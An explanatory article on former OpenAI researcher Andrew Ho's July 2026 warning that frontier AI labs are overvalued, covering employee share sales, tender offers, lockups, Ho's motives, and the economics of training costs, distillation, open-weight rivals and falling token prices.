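# Andrew Ho's July 2026 claim that AI labs are overvalued

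## How OpenAI staff shares were priced and sold before July 2026

Andrew Ho left OpenAI on 29 July 2026 after eight months as a researcher there. He then advised his former colleagues to sell their OpenAI shares when they could. He expected demand for AI to keep growing, but he thought investors were paying too much for OpenAI and the other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. He also held OpenAI shares that he could not yet sell.

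OpenAI is a private company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so they have no daily market price and employees cannot simply sell them through a broker. Start-ups now typically take longer to reach an IPO (initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares on an exchange) than most people stay in a job. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) puts the median age of a US company at its IPO at more than twelve years, up from six or seven a generation ago. Until the IPO, staff depend on whatever sales the company arranges.

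### Where a valuation comes from

A private company's valuation is extrapolated from a fairly small sale of shares. Buyers and the company agree on a price per share, and the headline valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. In December 2024, for example, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered OpenAI staff $210 a share, which matched a valuation of $157 billion (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*). Those figures imply roughly 750 million shares. SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion worth, or about 1% of the company.

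When a company sells new shares to raise money, its pre-money valuation is what the buyers think it is worth before their cash arrives, and its post-money valuation adds that cash. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed a $122 billion round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) put the pre-money valuation at $730 billion. The new investors were therefore buying about 14% of the company, and their price set the value of the other 86%.

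| Date | What investors bought | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New shares | $6.6 billion | $157 billion, post-money |
| December 2024 | Existing staff shares | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | New shares | $40 billion | $300 billion, post-money |
| October 2025 | Existing staff shares | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| March 2026 | New shares | $122 billion | $852 billion, post-money |

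There are reasons to treat the $852 billion valuation with caution. OpenAI described the $122 billion it raised as "committed capital", but some of the commitments were conditional. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, but $35 billion of that, more than a quarter of the whole round, depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, which put in $30 billion, also sell OpenAI computing power. A supplier that expects some of its investment to return as orders can afford to pay more for the shares than a pension fund could. But many ordinary financial investors joined the same round, including Fidelity, Temasek and funds of BlackRock, and banks raised over $3 billion of it from individuals.

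### How staff earn their shares

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay that year. Employees earn their shares gradually, a process called vesting, and keep the vested shares when they leave.

Most start-ups add a "cliff", an initial period when no shares vest. It usually lasts a year, after which the first 25% of the package vests at once, as Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, written for Carta, a firm that keeps share records for start-ups. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025, and in December 2025 it told staff that it was dropping the cliff altogether. The Journal reported that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal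 before their first shares vested. Nusca attributes the change to the labs competing for the same few researchers.

The change matters for Ho's case because someone who left after eight months would have received no equity under the old cliff. Under either of the later rules, that person keeps the equity vested over those eight months, which is a sixth of the package on an even four-year schedule. But someone who owns vested shares can't necessarily sell them.

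### What the law restricts and what the company restricts

US law requires a company to register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them, unless an exemption applies. Rule 701 exempts shares that a private company gives its workers as pay. Those shares are "restricted securities", according to the SEC's *Employee Benefit Plans* (2024), and the holder may not trade them freely without registration or another exemption.

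For most holders, the further exemption is Rule 144. The SEC's *Rule 144* (2013) explains that the owner of restricted shares must hold them for at least a year before selling to the public, or six months if the company files regular reports with the SEC. After a year, a holder with no control over the company does not have to meet any of the rule's other conditions. However, restricted shares usually carry a written notice, or legend, forbidding resale, and the agent who keeps the share register will not remove it without the company's consent. The SEC does not intervene if the company refuses.

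The law alone would make an ordinary employee wait about a year, but the contractual limits are tighter. OpenAI (2025) warned in a public notice that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any transfer without consent is void. The ban covers pledges, so an employee cannot use the shares as security for a loan without permission. It also covers the usual workarounds, such as a forward contract (a promise to hand over the shares later) or a sale through a special-purpose vehicle (a shell company that exists to hold the stock). OpenAI added that such deals could invalidate the underlying equity. The bylaws of its rival Anthropic (2026) similarly void any transfer made without board approval.

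These restrictions also affect OpenAI's valuation. At a listed company, staff who think the shares are too expensive can usually sell them, and outsiders can bet on a fall, both of which push the price down. An OpenAI employee with the same opinion is not permitted to act on it between company-approved sales, so the valuation mostly reflects the opinions of people who wanted to buy.

### The tender offers

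A company can consent to many share sales at once by holding a tender offer, in which eligible staff may sell vested shares to chosen investors at a set price. The company raises no money from the offer, but it decides who may take part and how much each person may sell, and it helps set the price.

In the December 2024 sale to SoftBank, about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could each sell up to $10 million in shares. If too many people wanted to sell, current staff had priority, but former staff were guaranteed at least $2 million in sales. Goldman reported that OpenAI had already loosened its rules after critics objected to earlier sales, which had penalised people who left for competitors.

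In a far larger sale in October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion (O'Brien 2025, *Sam Altman on AI bubble*, Associated Press). The sale was meant to keep employees from leaving, and the buyers included SoftBank, Thrive Capital, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price and the Emirati fund MGX. Some later accounts put the valuation at about $400 billion. Smalera notes both figures, but the higher one is better supported because it comes from reports at the time of the deal.

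More detail came out in a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. More than 600 people sold shares. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request, and about 75 sellers reached it. Those 75 would have taken about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, leaving an average of around $8 million for everyone else. Smalera reads the sale as a form of pay, sized for the people most likely to have very large offers from elsewhere. The uneven split fits that reading, but it would also occur if the earliest employees owned the most stock.

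Three of the reports on these sales mention a two-year requirement, but they describe it differently. Goldman reported that sellers in 2024 needed stock units that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier. The Decoder reported that employees had to have held their shares for at least two years before the 2025 sale. Two months before that sale closed, Clark (2025) reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that employees had to have worked at the company for at least two years. With eight months' service, Ho would have met none of these conditions, so he could not have sold under the rules of 2024 and 2025.

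The difference still matters for someone who has left. If eligibility depends on how long a person has held the shares, an employee who joined in late 2025 would begin to qualify around the end of 2027, whether or not they still worked there. If it depends on length of service, a person who resigned after eight months would never qualify, and could sell only after an IPO or if OpenAI changed its rules, which it has done more than once.

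### The IPO filing and the lockup

An IPO would replace these occasional sales with a public market. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document a company must file before it can list. In the announcement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI wrote, "We have not decided on timing yet; it may be a while", and said that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO with US$1 trillion valuation target* (2026) cited earlier Reuters reporting that a listing could come as early as September, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

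After a company lists, staff usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Holders who do not control the company can start to resell shares from Rule 701 grants 90 days after the company becomes subject to SEC reporting, according to NASPP, an association of stock-plan professionals. The wait is usually longer because of the lockup, a contract in which staff and early investors agree with the banks running the IPO not to sell for a set period, traditionally 180 days. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), a rush of insider selling could depress the price, and new investors tend to read it as a lack of confidence. Cooley adds that some recent IPOs have released employees early. Under a 180-day lockup with no early release, OpenAI staff could not have sold on the exchange until about the end of February 2027, even if the company had listed at the start of September 2026.

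A share price can change a lot during a six-month lockup. Tech Brew's article on OpenAI's staff sales notes that many employees in the dot-com boom had to wait to sell even after their companies went public, and lost much of their paper wealth when the bubble burst. The price may also fall before a lockup ends, because investors know the date and expect more shares to come onto the market.

### Staff who chose not to sell

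Many Anthropic employees kept their shares when they had a chance to sell in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in early February that Anthropic was preparing to let some staff sell at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the pre-money figure under discussion for its next funding round. The round closed that month and raised $30 billion. In the tender that followed in April, investors reportedly hoped to buy about $6 billion of stock but could not find enough sellers.

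Augment, a broker in private shares, argues that the shortfall shows the $350 billion was an administered price, because at a market-clearing price the shares on offer would roughly have matched demand. Outside offers also suggest this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reports that by mid-April investors had proposed a new round at about $800 billion or more, which Anthropic had so far resisted. Offers are weaker evidence than completed sales, and Augment makes money from interest in private shares. Still, within weeks the staff who held back from selling had reason to be pleased with their decision.

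The research firm PitchBook reported that employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, were increasingly turning tender offers down. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's at $852B. Employees still won't sell*, quotes no employees but suggests a motive, which is that anyone who sold OpenAI shares at the $157 billion valuation of late 2024 saw the valuation rise more than fivefold in about eighteen months. That somewhat overstates the gain a seller missed, because part of the rise was new money from investors, who received new shares for it. Allowing for the funding rounds of March 2025 and March 2026, the price of each share rose about fourfold, or less if OpenAI issued other shares in between.

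These employees knew the companies well and had money at stake, so their reluctance to sell is some evidence against Ho's claim. It suggests that the shares were not obviously overpriced. But people who have just watched a price quadruple often expect it to keep rising, and understanding a lab's research does not mean knowing what the stock market will pay for it. Some OpenAI staff had also taken out millions of dollars in October 2025 and could afford to risk keeping their remaining shares.

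SpaceX's IPO in June 2026 was an early test. The company sold shares at $135, and the price passed $200 in the first week before falling to between $108 and $115 by 3 August. In December 2025, employees had been able to sell at $421 a share, or about $84 after adjusting for a later five-for-one split. Those who kept their shares were still ahead by roughly 30%, while IPO buyers were down 15% to 20%. But only about 4% of SpaceX's shares were publicly held, so the price may not hold if other shareholders sell heavily.

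## What Andrew Ho did and said on 29 and 30 July 2026

Ho joined OpenAI's technical staff in late 2025, according to *OpenAI前员工刚跑路就喊话* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). His published work there was in biology. A month before he left, Li and Ho (2026) introduced 129 problems in *GeneBench-Pro* that test how well AI agents analyse messy genetic and medical data. They had already built an easier version.

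On Wednesday 29 July, Ho announced on X that he was leaving to start a company, not yet named, that would sell reinforcement learning datasets to the frontier labs. These datasets are sets of tasks with a way to grade the answers, which labs use to train models by rewarding good results. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* quotes his written announcement, in which he argued that most work is "highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment".

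### The advice to sell

At about 5 a.m. the next day, still awake, Ho posted again, this time for his former colleagues. In the fullest account, *‘I’m just stuck’*, Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg (2026) quotes him as writing, "I would strongly recommend taking liquidity if you're eligible for tender offers". Taking liquidity means selling shares for cash. He thought it "somewhat implausible" that the valuation would double after the IPO, but added that "it does certainly seem plausible that it could go down by 50%".

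That statement is more careful than "sell everything". Ho addressed people eligible for a tender offer, gave no probabilities and set no date. He also left it unclear which valuation he was measuring from. From the March valuation of $852 billion, a 50% fall would take OpenAI to $426 billion and a doubling would take it to $1.7 trillion. If he meant from the IPO price, and OpenAI listed at the reported target of $1 trillion, the outcomes would be $500 billion and $2 trillion. After a 50% fall from the March valuation, each share would be worth roughly a quarter less than staff received in the October 2025 tender, allowing for the new shares OpenAI sold in March.

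His comparison works as a rule for selling only if the holder also considers how likely each outcome is. If the shares could only double or halve, a holder would either gain 100% or lose 50%, so someone who cared only about the average result should keep them if the chance of doubling was above one in three. Most people don't treat their savings that way. For an employee with nearly everything in OpenAI stock, a halving might hurt as much as a doubling would help, and then keeping the shares would make sense only if the chance of doubling was above one in two.

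So an employee who thought $852 billion was a fair price could still sensibly follow Ho's advice, to avoid having so much money in one company. Ho went further and wrote that the frontier labs were overvalued. These included OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) had put at $965 billion in June.

According to QbitAI, Ho had two reasons for selling before the IPO. First, private investors will accept years of losses and pay for a distant prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but he expected stock-market investors to look at cash flow, profit and growth. Second, staff would have to wait out the lockup after the IPO, and many would probably sell as soon as it ended.

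The point about the lockup is sound. The contrast between private and public investors is less secure, since public investors have often paid high prices for companies with no profits. The early jump in SpaceX's shares after its June IPO suggests that they will still pay for distant promises, though the shares' later fall gives Ho some support.

### A bad week for technology shares

Hundreds of thousands of people had seen the posts by the time Ho woke up. "It was kind of remarkable," he told Fortune. The posts spread partly because technology shares were already falling. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, was in or close to a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak.

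Reports differ on which day the Nasdaq-100 entered a correction. KFBK News Radio's *Nasdaq-100 Dips Into Correction As Global Chip Stocks Plunge* (2026) dates it to Tuesday 28 July, while Roytburg dates it to Wednesday. On Wednesday afternoon, International Business Times' *Tech Stocks Slide As Nasdaq 100 Nears Correction* (2026) still described the index as approaching a correction. The reports most likely differ because the index was moving back and forth across the 10% decline that defines a correction.

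Shares in Meta and Google, two of the heaviest spenders on AI, had fallen. Meta's dropped 10% on Wednesday, and Google's had dropped 8% the week before. Roytburg attributes both falls to fears that the companies paying for the AI build-out would not get their money back. She describes Ho's view as close to Wall Street's.

Ho still thinks the build-out is necessary. He told Roytburg that the "people making out really happily here are Nvidia and Micron", which sell chips to all the competing companies. Chip shares were among those that fell the most that Tuesday. KFBK News Radio attributed the fall to worries about AI spending, growing Chinese competition and stretched valuations. Ho shared the last two worries, but investors were selling the companies he considered the winners.

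Ho did not predict the sell-off, which began before he posted. It may have made his readers more receptive and influenced his mood at five in the morning.

### What he told Fortune

Ho spoke to Roytburg later that Thursday, and Fortune published the article the same afternoon. He said he had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares and could not legally sell them until after the IPO and the lockup. "So I'm just stuck," he said. The obstacle is mostly OpenAI's ban on transfers rather than the law. He could not follow his own advice because he evidently did not expect to qualify for a tender offer before the IPO.

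If OpenAI spread his equity evenly over four years, $700,000 for eight months implies a full package of about $4.2 million. By resigning, he would have given up the other $3.5 million, at the same share price. Many founders leave well-paid jobs without thinking their employer is overvalued, so his resignation is weak evidence that he thought OpenAI was. But leaving would have been easier if he expected the shares to fall.

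QbitAI points out that the holding was small compared with the payouts in OpenAI's October 2025 tender, but the fact that a researcher could build it up in eight months is a sign of how high the valuation had gone. Ho told Roytburg that it was "this huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it.

He was optimistic about the wider industry. He expected demand for inference, which means running trained models to answer users, to rise dramatically. He also expected a shortage of computing power soon and thought the new data centres were needed. But he said he was "paranoid" about cheap competing models that force the frontier labs to spend more and more on training, so that their revenue never quite catches up.

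Ho's optimism about demand is consistent with his claim that the labs are overvalued. A company can be overvalued without being part of a bubble, in which prices usually depend on imaginary demand or on buyers who hope to resell. Ho thinks the demand is real but that the labs capture only a fraction of the value their models create. On that view, AI could transform the economy while OpenAI's shareholders lose money, because much of the profit would go to chip makers and to the businesses that use the models.

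Fortune China republished the article on 4 August with a translation, *前OpenAI研究员手握70万美元股权,却称其估值虚高* (2026), in which Ho writes that there is a bubble in the labs' valuations. In the English original, he writes only that the labs are "overvalued".

### Why he left

Ho's main reason for leaving seems to have been technical. Roytburg writes "And that's why he left" right after explaining Ho's view that models have improved fastest on tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematical proofs and code. Ho expected the next gains to come from work that takes more judgement, and he wanted to sell the data for it.

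The other accounts agree. The Decoder reports that he left convinced that language models generalise poorly to unfamiliar tasks, and that he blamed a shortage of training data. QbitAI connects the new company to his belief that good training data will become scarcer than computing power. The Decoder's account deserves the most weight because it draws on what Ho wrote when he resigned, the day before his posts about shares made news.

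His opinion of the valuations may still have played a part. Someone who thinks the labs are overpriced but expects them to keep spending heavily has a reason to stop being paid in their shares and start selling to them for cash. But there is no good evidence that he resigned mainly because of the share price, and the technical motive is enough to explain his decision.

### What he stood to gain and lose

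Ho's claim about the valuation went against his own interests. If investors believed him, the price of his shares would fall before he could sell any. He could not profit from a fall either, because OpenAI's rules forbid the kinds of private deal that might let a holder lock in today's price. This makes it hard to dismiss the posts as an attempt to move the market in his favour.

Ho's start-up stands to benefit if the labs accept that they are short of data, and he was forecasting that they would spend more than $100 billion on it. That is a reason to be wary of his claim that a lack of data is holding models back. He may well have started the company because he believed this, but his business now depends on it.

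The same business gives Ho no obvious reason to talk valuations down. The labs he called overvalued are his intended customers, and they fund much of their research with investors' money. If their valuations halved, they would find it harder to raise money and might spend less on outside data. Ho's forecast of rising data budgets is therefore slightly at odds with his warning about share prices. Both could come true if the labs kept buying data for fear of falling behind while their shareholders lost money.

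Ho did gain publicity. By Thursday, his day-old company was drawing what Roytburg calls "heavy interest." Such attention helps a founder looking for customers and staff, and a warning about OpenAI's shares attracts more of it than a post about datasets. But he also risked losing money on $700,000 of stock.

### How much his view counts as evidence

Ho had seen firsthand how models fail at scientific analysis, so he is worth listening to on the technical questions. Describing the mood at OpenAI, he told Roytburg that most investors and most of his peers were comfortable with the rising costs because they expected a breakthrough in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He suspected that most former colleagues did not think much about their equity. He said of life at the lab, "Don't think too hard about these questions," and added that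 this was "maybe for the best."

If he is right about that mood, OpenAI's valuation depends heavily on one technical forecast that many of its investors share. But this is one person's impression after eight months, and he would have known his colleagues' opinions far better than those of the investors.

Ho did not claim to have seen OpenAI's accounts, training budget or IPO plans. Confidentiality would probably have stopped him from citing such figures even if he had. When he calculated the revenue a trillion-dollar lab would need, he used round, hypothetical numbers that an outsider could have chosen. Roytburg mentions "a little background in finance", but Ho's job was research. His having worked at OpenAI therefore adds little to his financial argument.

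The labs employ so many people that some will think the shares too expensive at almost any price, and reporters will naturally write about the one who posts that opinion. A larger group of employees turned down tender offers earlier in 2026, backing the opposite opinion with their own money. They also had reasons that had little to do with careful valuation, so the number of insiders on each side is weak evidence of whether the labs are overvalued.

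Few published responses addressed his advice about shares. Roytburg reports no comment from OpenAI. She contrasts Ho with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose more hopeful argument was already circulating in Silicon Valley that week. Patel thought recursive self-improvement could multiply both the price of computing power and the labs' revenue by ten.

The Decoder found some agreement from Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher who argues that the newest models are becoming more specialised instead of more generally capable. Hunt was only about 40% confident in this, and he was discussing what models can do, not what the labs are worth.

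## The financial argument: revenue, training costs and cheap rivals

Some people argue that a frontier lab could be worth $1 trillion because running AI models for customers has a high gross margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before training, research and overheads. According to QbitAI, Ho replied that if a lab kept an 80% gross margin for the long term and investors valued it at 20 times its yearly profit (its price-earnings multiple), it would need revenue of roughly $100 billion to $200 billion a year to be worth $1 trillion.

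### Ho's sum

Leaving out tax, the calculation is:

value = multiple × (gross margin × revenue − training and other costs)

At 20 times profit, a $1 trillion valuation requires $50 billion of profit. If serving customers costs 20% of revenue, a lab with $100 billion of revenue has $80 billion left, so it can spend up to $30 billion on training, staff and everything else. With $200 billion of revenue, it has $160 billion left and can spend up to $110 billion. A lab whose only cost was serving customers would need just $62.5 billion of revenue. Ho's range starts well above that, presumably to leave room for training.

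The last two columns below give the most that a $1 trillion lab could spend on training and everything else under different assumptions.

| Gross margin | Multiple | Profit needed | Room at $100 billion revenue | Room at $200 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | $50 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |
| 80% | 30 | $33 billion | $47 billion | $127 billion |
| 80% | 15 | $67 billion | $13 billion | $93 billion |
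| 60% | 20 | $50 billion | $10 billion | $70 billion |
| 60% | 15 | $67 billion | None | $53 billion |

At the US federal tax rate of 21%, a lab needs about $63 billion in pre-tax profit to keep $50 billion, which lowers the amount left for costs in the first row by another $13 billion.

The multiple depends mostly on how fast investors expect profits to grow. For a company that pays out all its profit and grows at a steady rate forever, the textbook multiple is 1 divided by the gap between the return investors want and the growth rate. If they want 10% a year and expect 5% growth, the multiple is 20. At 7% growth it is 33, and at 3% it is 14. The same $50 billion of profit could support a valuation of $1.7 trillion at 7% growth or $700 billion at 3%.

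A multiple of 20 times profit suits a fairly mature company. Investors in a lab whose sales are multiplying will pay now for profits they expect years later, so the lab does not need $50 billion of profit today. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $47 billion in May 2026, and two more doublings would take it close to the top of Ho's range. But the longer investors wait, the more profit the lab eventually needs. Investors who buy in at a $1 trillion valuation today and want 10% a year need the company to be worth $1.6 trillion in five years. At the same multiple, that requires about $80 billion of profit, or more if the lab issues new shares in the meantime.

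Ho's calculation does not rule out a $1 trillion lab. It assumes a higher margin than many software companies earn, and it requires revenue that the labs might reach. His doubts are about the last term in the formula.

### The Red Queen's race

Ho argued that a lab cannot operate like a software company that only serves its existing product, because it has to keep paying for the next model. Roytburg compares this to a "Red Queen's race", after the queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in place.

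Each new model costs a lab more than the last. For a while the new model is the best on the market and customers pay extra for it. Then cheaper rivals, such as Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, nearly match it and the extra income shrinks. The lab must then pay for another, costlier model to get that income back, or gradually lose customers.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and rivals match it after four months. To recover the money in that time, the lab must earn $2.5 billion a month more in gross profit than it would have without the model. With an eight-month lead, it needs half as much per month. The example overstates the difficulty, because customers don't all leave the day a rival catches up, but it shows why the length of the lead matters as much as the cost of training.

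A lab can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable, so yearly losses alone would not prove Ho right. If each model costs three times as much as the one before and brings in twice its own cost over the following year, a lab that spent $1 billion on its last model takes in $2 billion while spending $3 billion on the next. Its losses grow every year but end as soon as it stops raising its budget. According to The Decoder, Ho regards the labs as chronically unprofitable because he thinks they can't stop.

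Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, which rises with sales and isn't evidence that labs must keep spending on new models to stay competitive. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes research costs as the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, and reports that experiments take most of their computing budget.

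OpenAI and Anthropic are also releasing models more often. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate that the two companies have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 and 120 days in the two earlier periods they studied.

### How long a lead lasts

Kimi and many of the Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Any hosting company can sell access to them, so competition tends to keep their prices close to the cost of running them.

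Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones range from about four to ten months. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months on a test of judging furniture assembly from photographs. A British government institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

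Estimates of how far open models lag vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they can see, so the longer estimate is probably closer to what a paying customer would notice.

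Cloutier and colleagues think the lag is shrinking. They measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model in each of three eras, and found that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. But three eras is a small sample, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag was slightly higher in May 2026 than in October 2025. The SemiAnalysis team also preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

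A lab's lead over other frontier labs can be much shorter. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI had undercut Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point lower and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). Presumably, OpenAI would rather lose some of Astra's sales to its own model than to a competitor's.

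### What distillation contributes

Ho told Roytburg that cheaper competitors can close the gap for a fraction of the cost through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts and trains a cheaper model on the answers. This avoids some of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer had to pay for. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models.

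In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considered whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and guessed that it probably cuts the computing a rival needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The evidence is thin. One open model, Olmo 3, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data. Distillation was only part of the method, so in that case it reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six.

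Distillation does not need much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But very small distilled models lose much of the original model's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on a benchmark of hard science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models can also be worse at recalling facts, and their developers probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

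The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* similarly attributes part of China's lead in open models to Chinese labs' own researchers and computing power, rather than to distillation. It argues that distillation matters most in the costly last step from a strong model to one near the frontier. Ho is right to worry about distillation because this step erodes a leader's advantage. But a rival that depends on copying the leader's answers will usually stay behind, and the leader can slow it down by keeping its best model private for longer.

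### Falling prices

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Prices have fallen quickly at the top of the market too. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, then about ten weeks old, at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI also charged 20% less for Astra's successor than for Astra.

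A price cut does not have to reduce the gross margin. When OpenAI halved the price of its mid-range model in September, it credited more efficient inference and caching, which reuses earlier computations (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). If the cost of serving customers also halves, an 80% margin stays at 80%. But the lab then has to sell twice as much to earn the same gross profit, and it still has to pay for training.

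The prices businesses pay have fallen more slowly than benchmark costs, since many switch to newer and better models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. The average price its American customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. At that price, the labs need to sell 69% more tokens than in March to earn the same revenue.

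Ramp's data fit Ho's prediction about prices, but they suggest a different cause. Only 3.6% of the businesses used open-source or Chinese models. Most of the pressure on prices seems to have come from competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, and from customers choosing the labs' own mid-range models.

Developers may be more willing than the average company to use open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models, and Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) quotes Airbnb's chief executive as saying that the company relies heavily on Qwen. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's developer service handled in late March. A few heavy users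 could account for much of Fireworks' traffic.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies take in about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their main effect so far is probably to limit what the American labs can charge. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that the company had cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. The cut can benefit even customers who never consider switching to a Chinese model such as Kimi.

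### Why cheaper use can raise spending

Lower prices can increase total spending if they lead people to use much more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applied the idea to AI in April, arguing that use was growing faster than costs were falling.

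Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so this was plainly true for a while. Ramp's later data are less encouraging. The top 1% of its customers, who provide about 80% of the two labs' business revenue on its platform, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, while prices were falling. One month doesn't establish a trend, but some of these companies had begun steering staff away from the most expensive models, and that could last.

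Customers still pay more for the best models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the per-token price of its previous top model, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. In September, Ramp's customers paid Anthropic 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its edge was "wearing down".

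Ho already expects demand to rise sharply, so citing the Jevons paradox addresses only part of his argument. The labs' shareholders can do well only if enough customers keep paying extra for the newest model to cover its training cost.

### Why debt makes small errors dangerous

A lab has to order chips and data centres long before it knows what the next model will earn. Ho told Roytburg that, with all the debt the labs are taking on, a slight miscalculation "can be the difference between life or death for a company".

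His own calculation supports this. If the lab with $200 billion of revenue can't cut its $110 billion of training and other costs in time, revenue 16% below forecast would reduce its profit from $50 billion to $25 billion and, at the same multiple, halve its value. A 31% shortfall would leave it with no profit. A 16% forecasting error is small for a company growing this fast. A lab that expected its sales to triple in a year would miss its forecast by slightly more than that if they grew 2.5-fold.

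The lab with $100 billion of revenue and $30 billion of other costs is safer, because its sales would have to fall 31% short of expectations to halve its value. Heavy spending on training makes a lab more fragile even when the extra revenue pays for it.

Much of the borrowing does not appear directly on the labs' books. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's new computing capacity, including about $34.5 billion for chip systems. A separate company borrows the money for the chip systems, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years, then uses Anthropic's payments to repay the lenders. If the lease covers the whole $34.5 billion, Anthropic must pay an average of about $7 billion a year before interest. It will still owe those payments long after competitors have caught up with the models it is training now.

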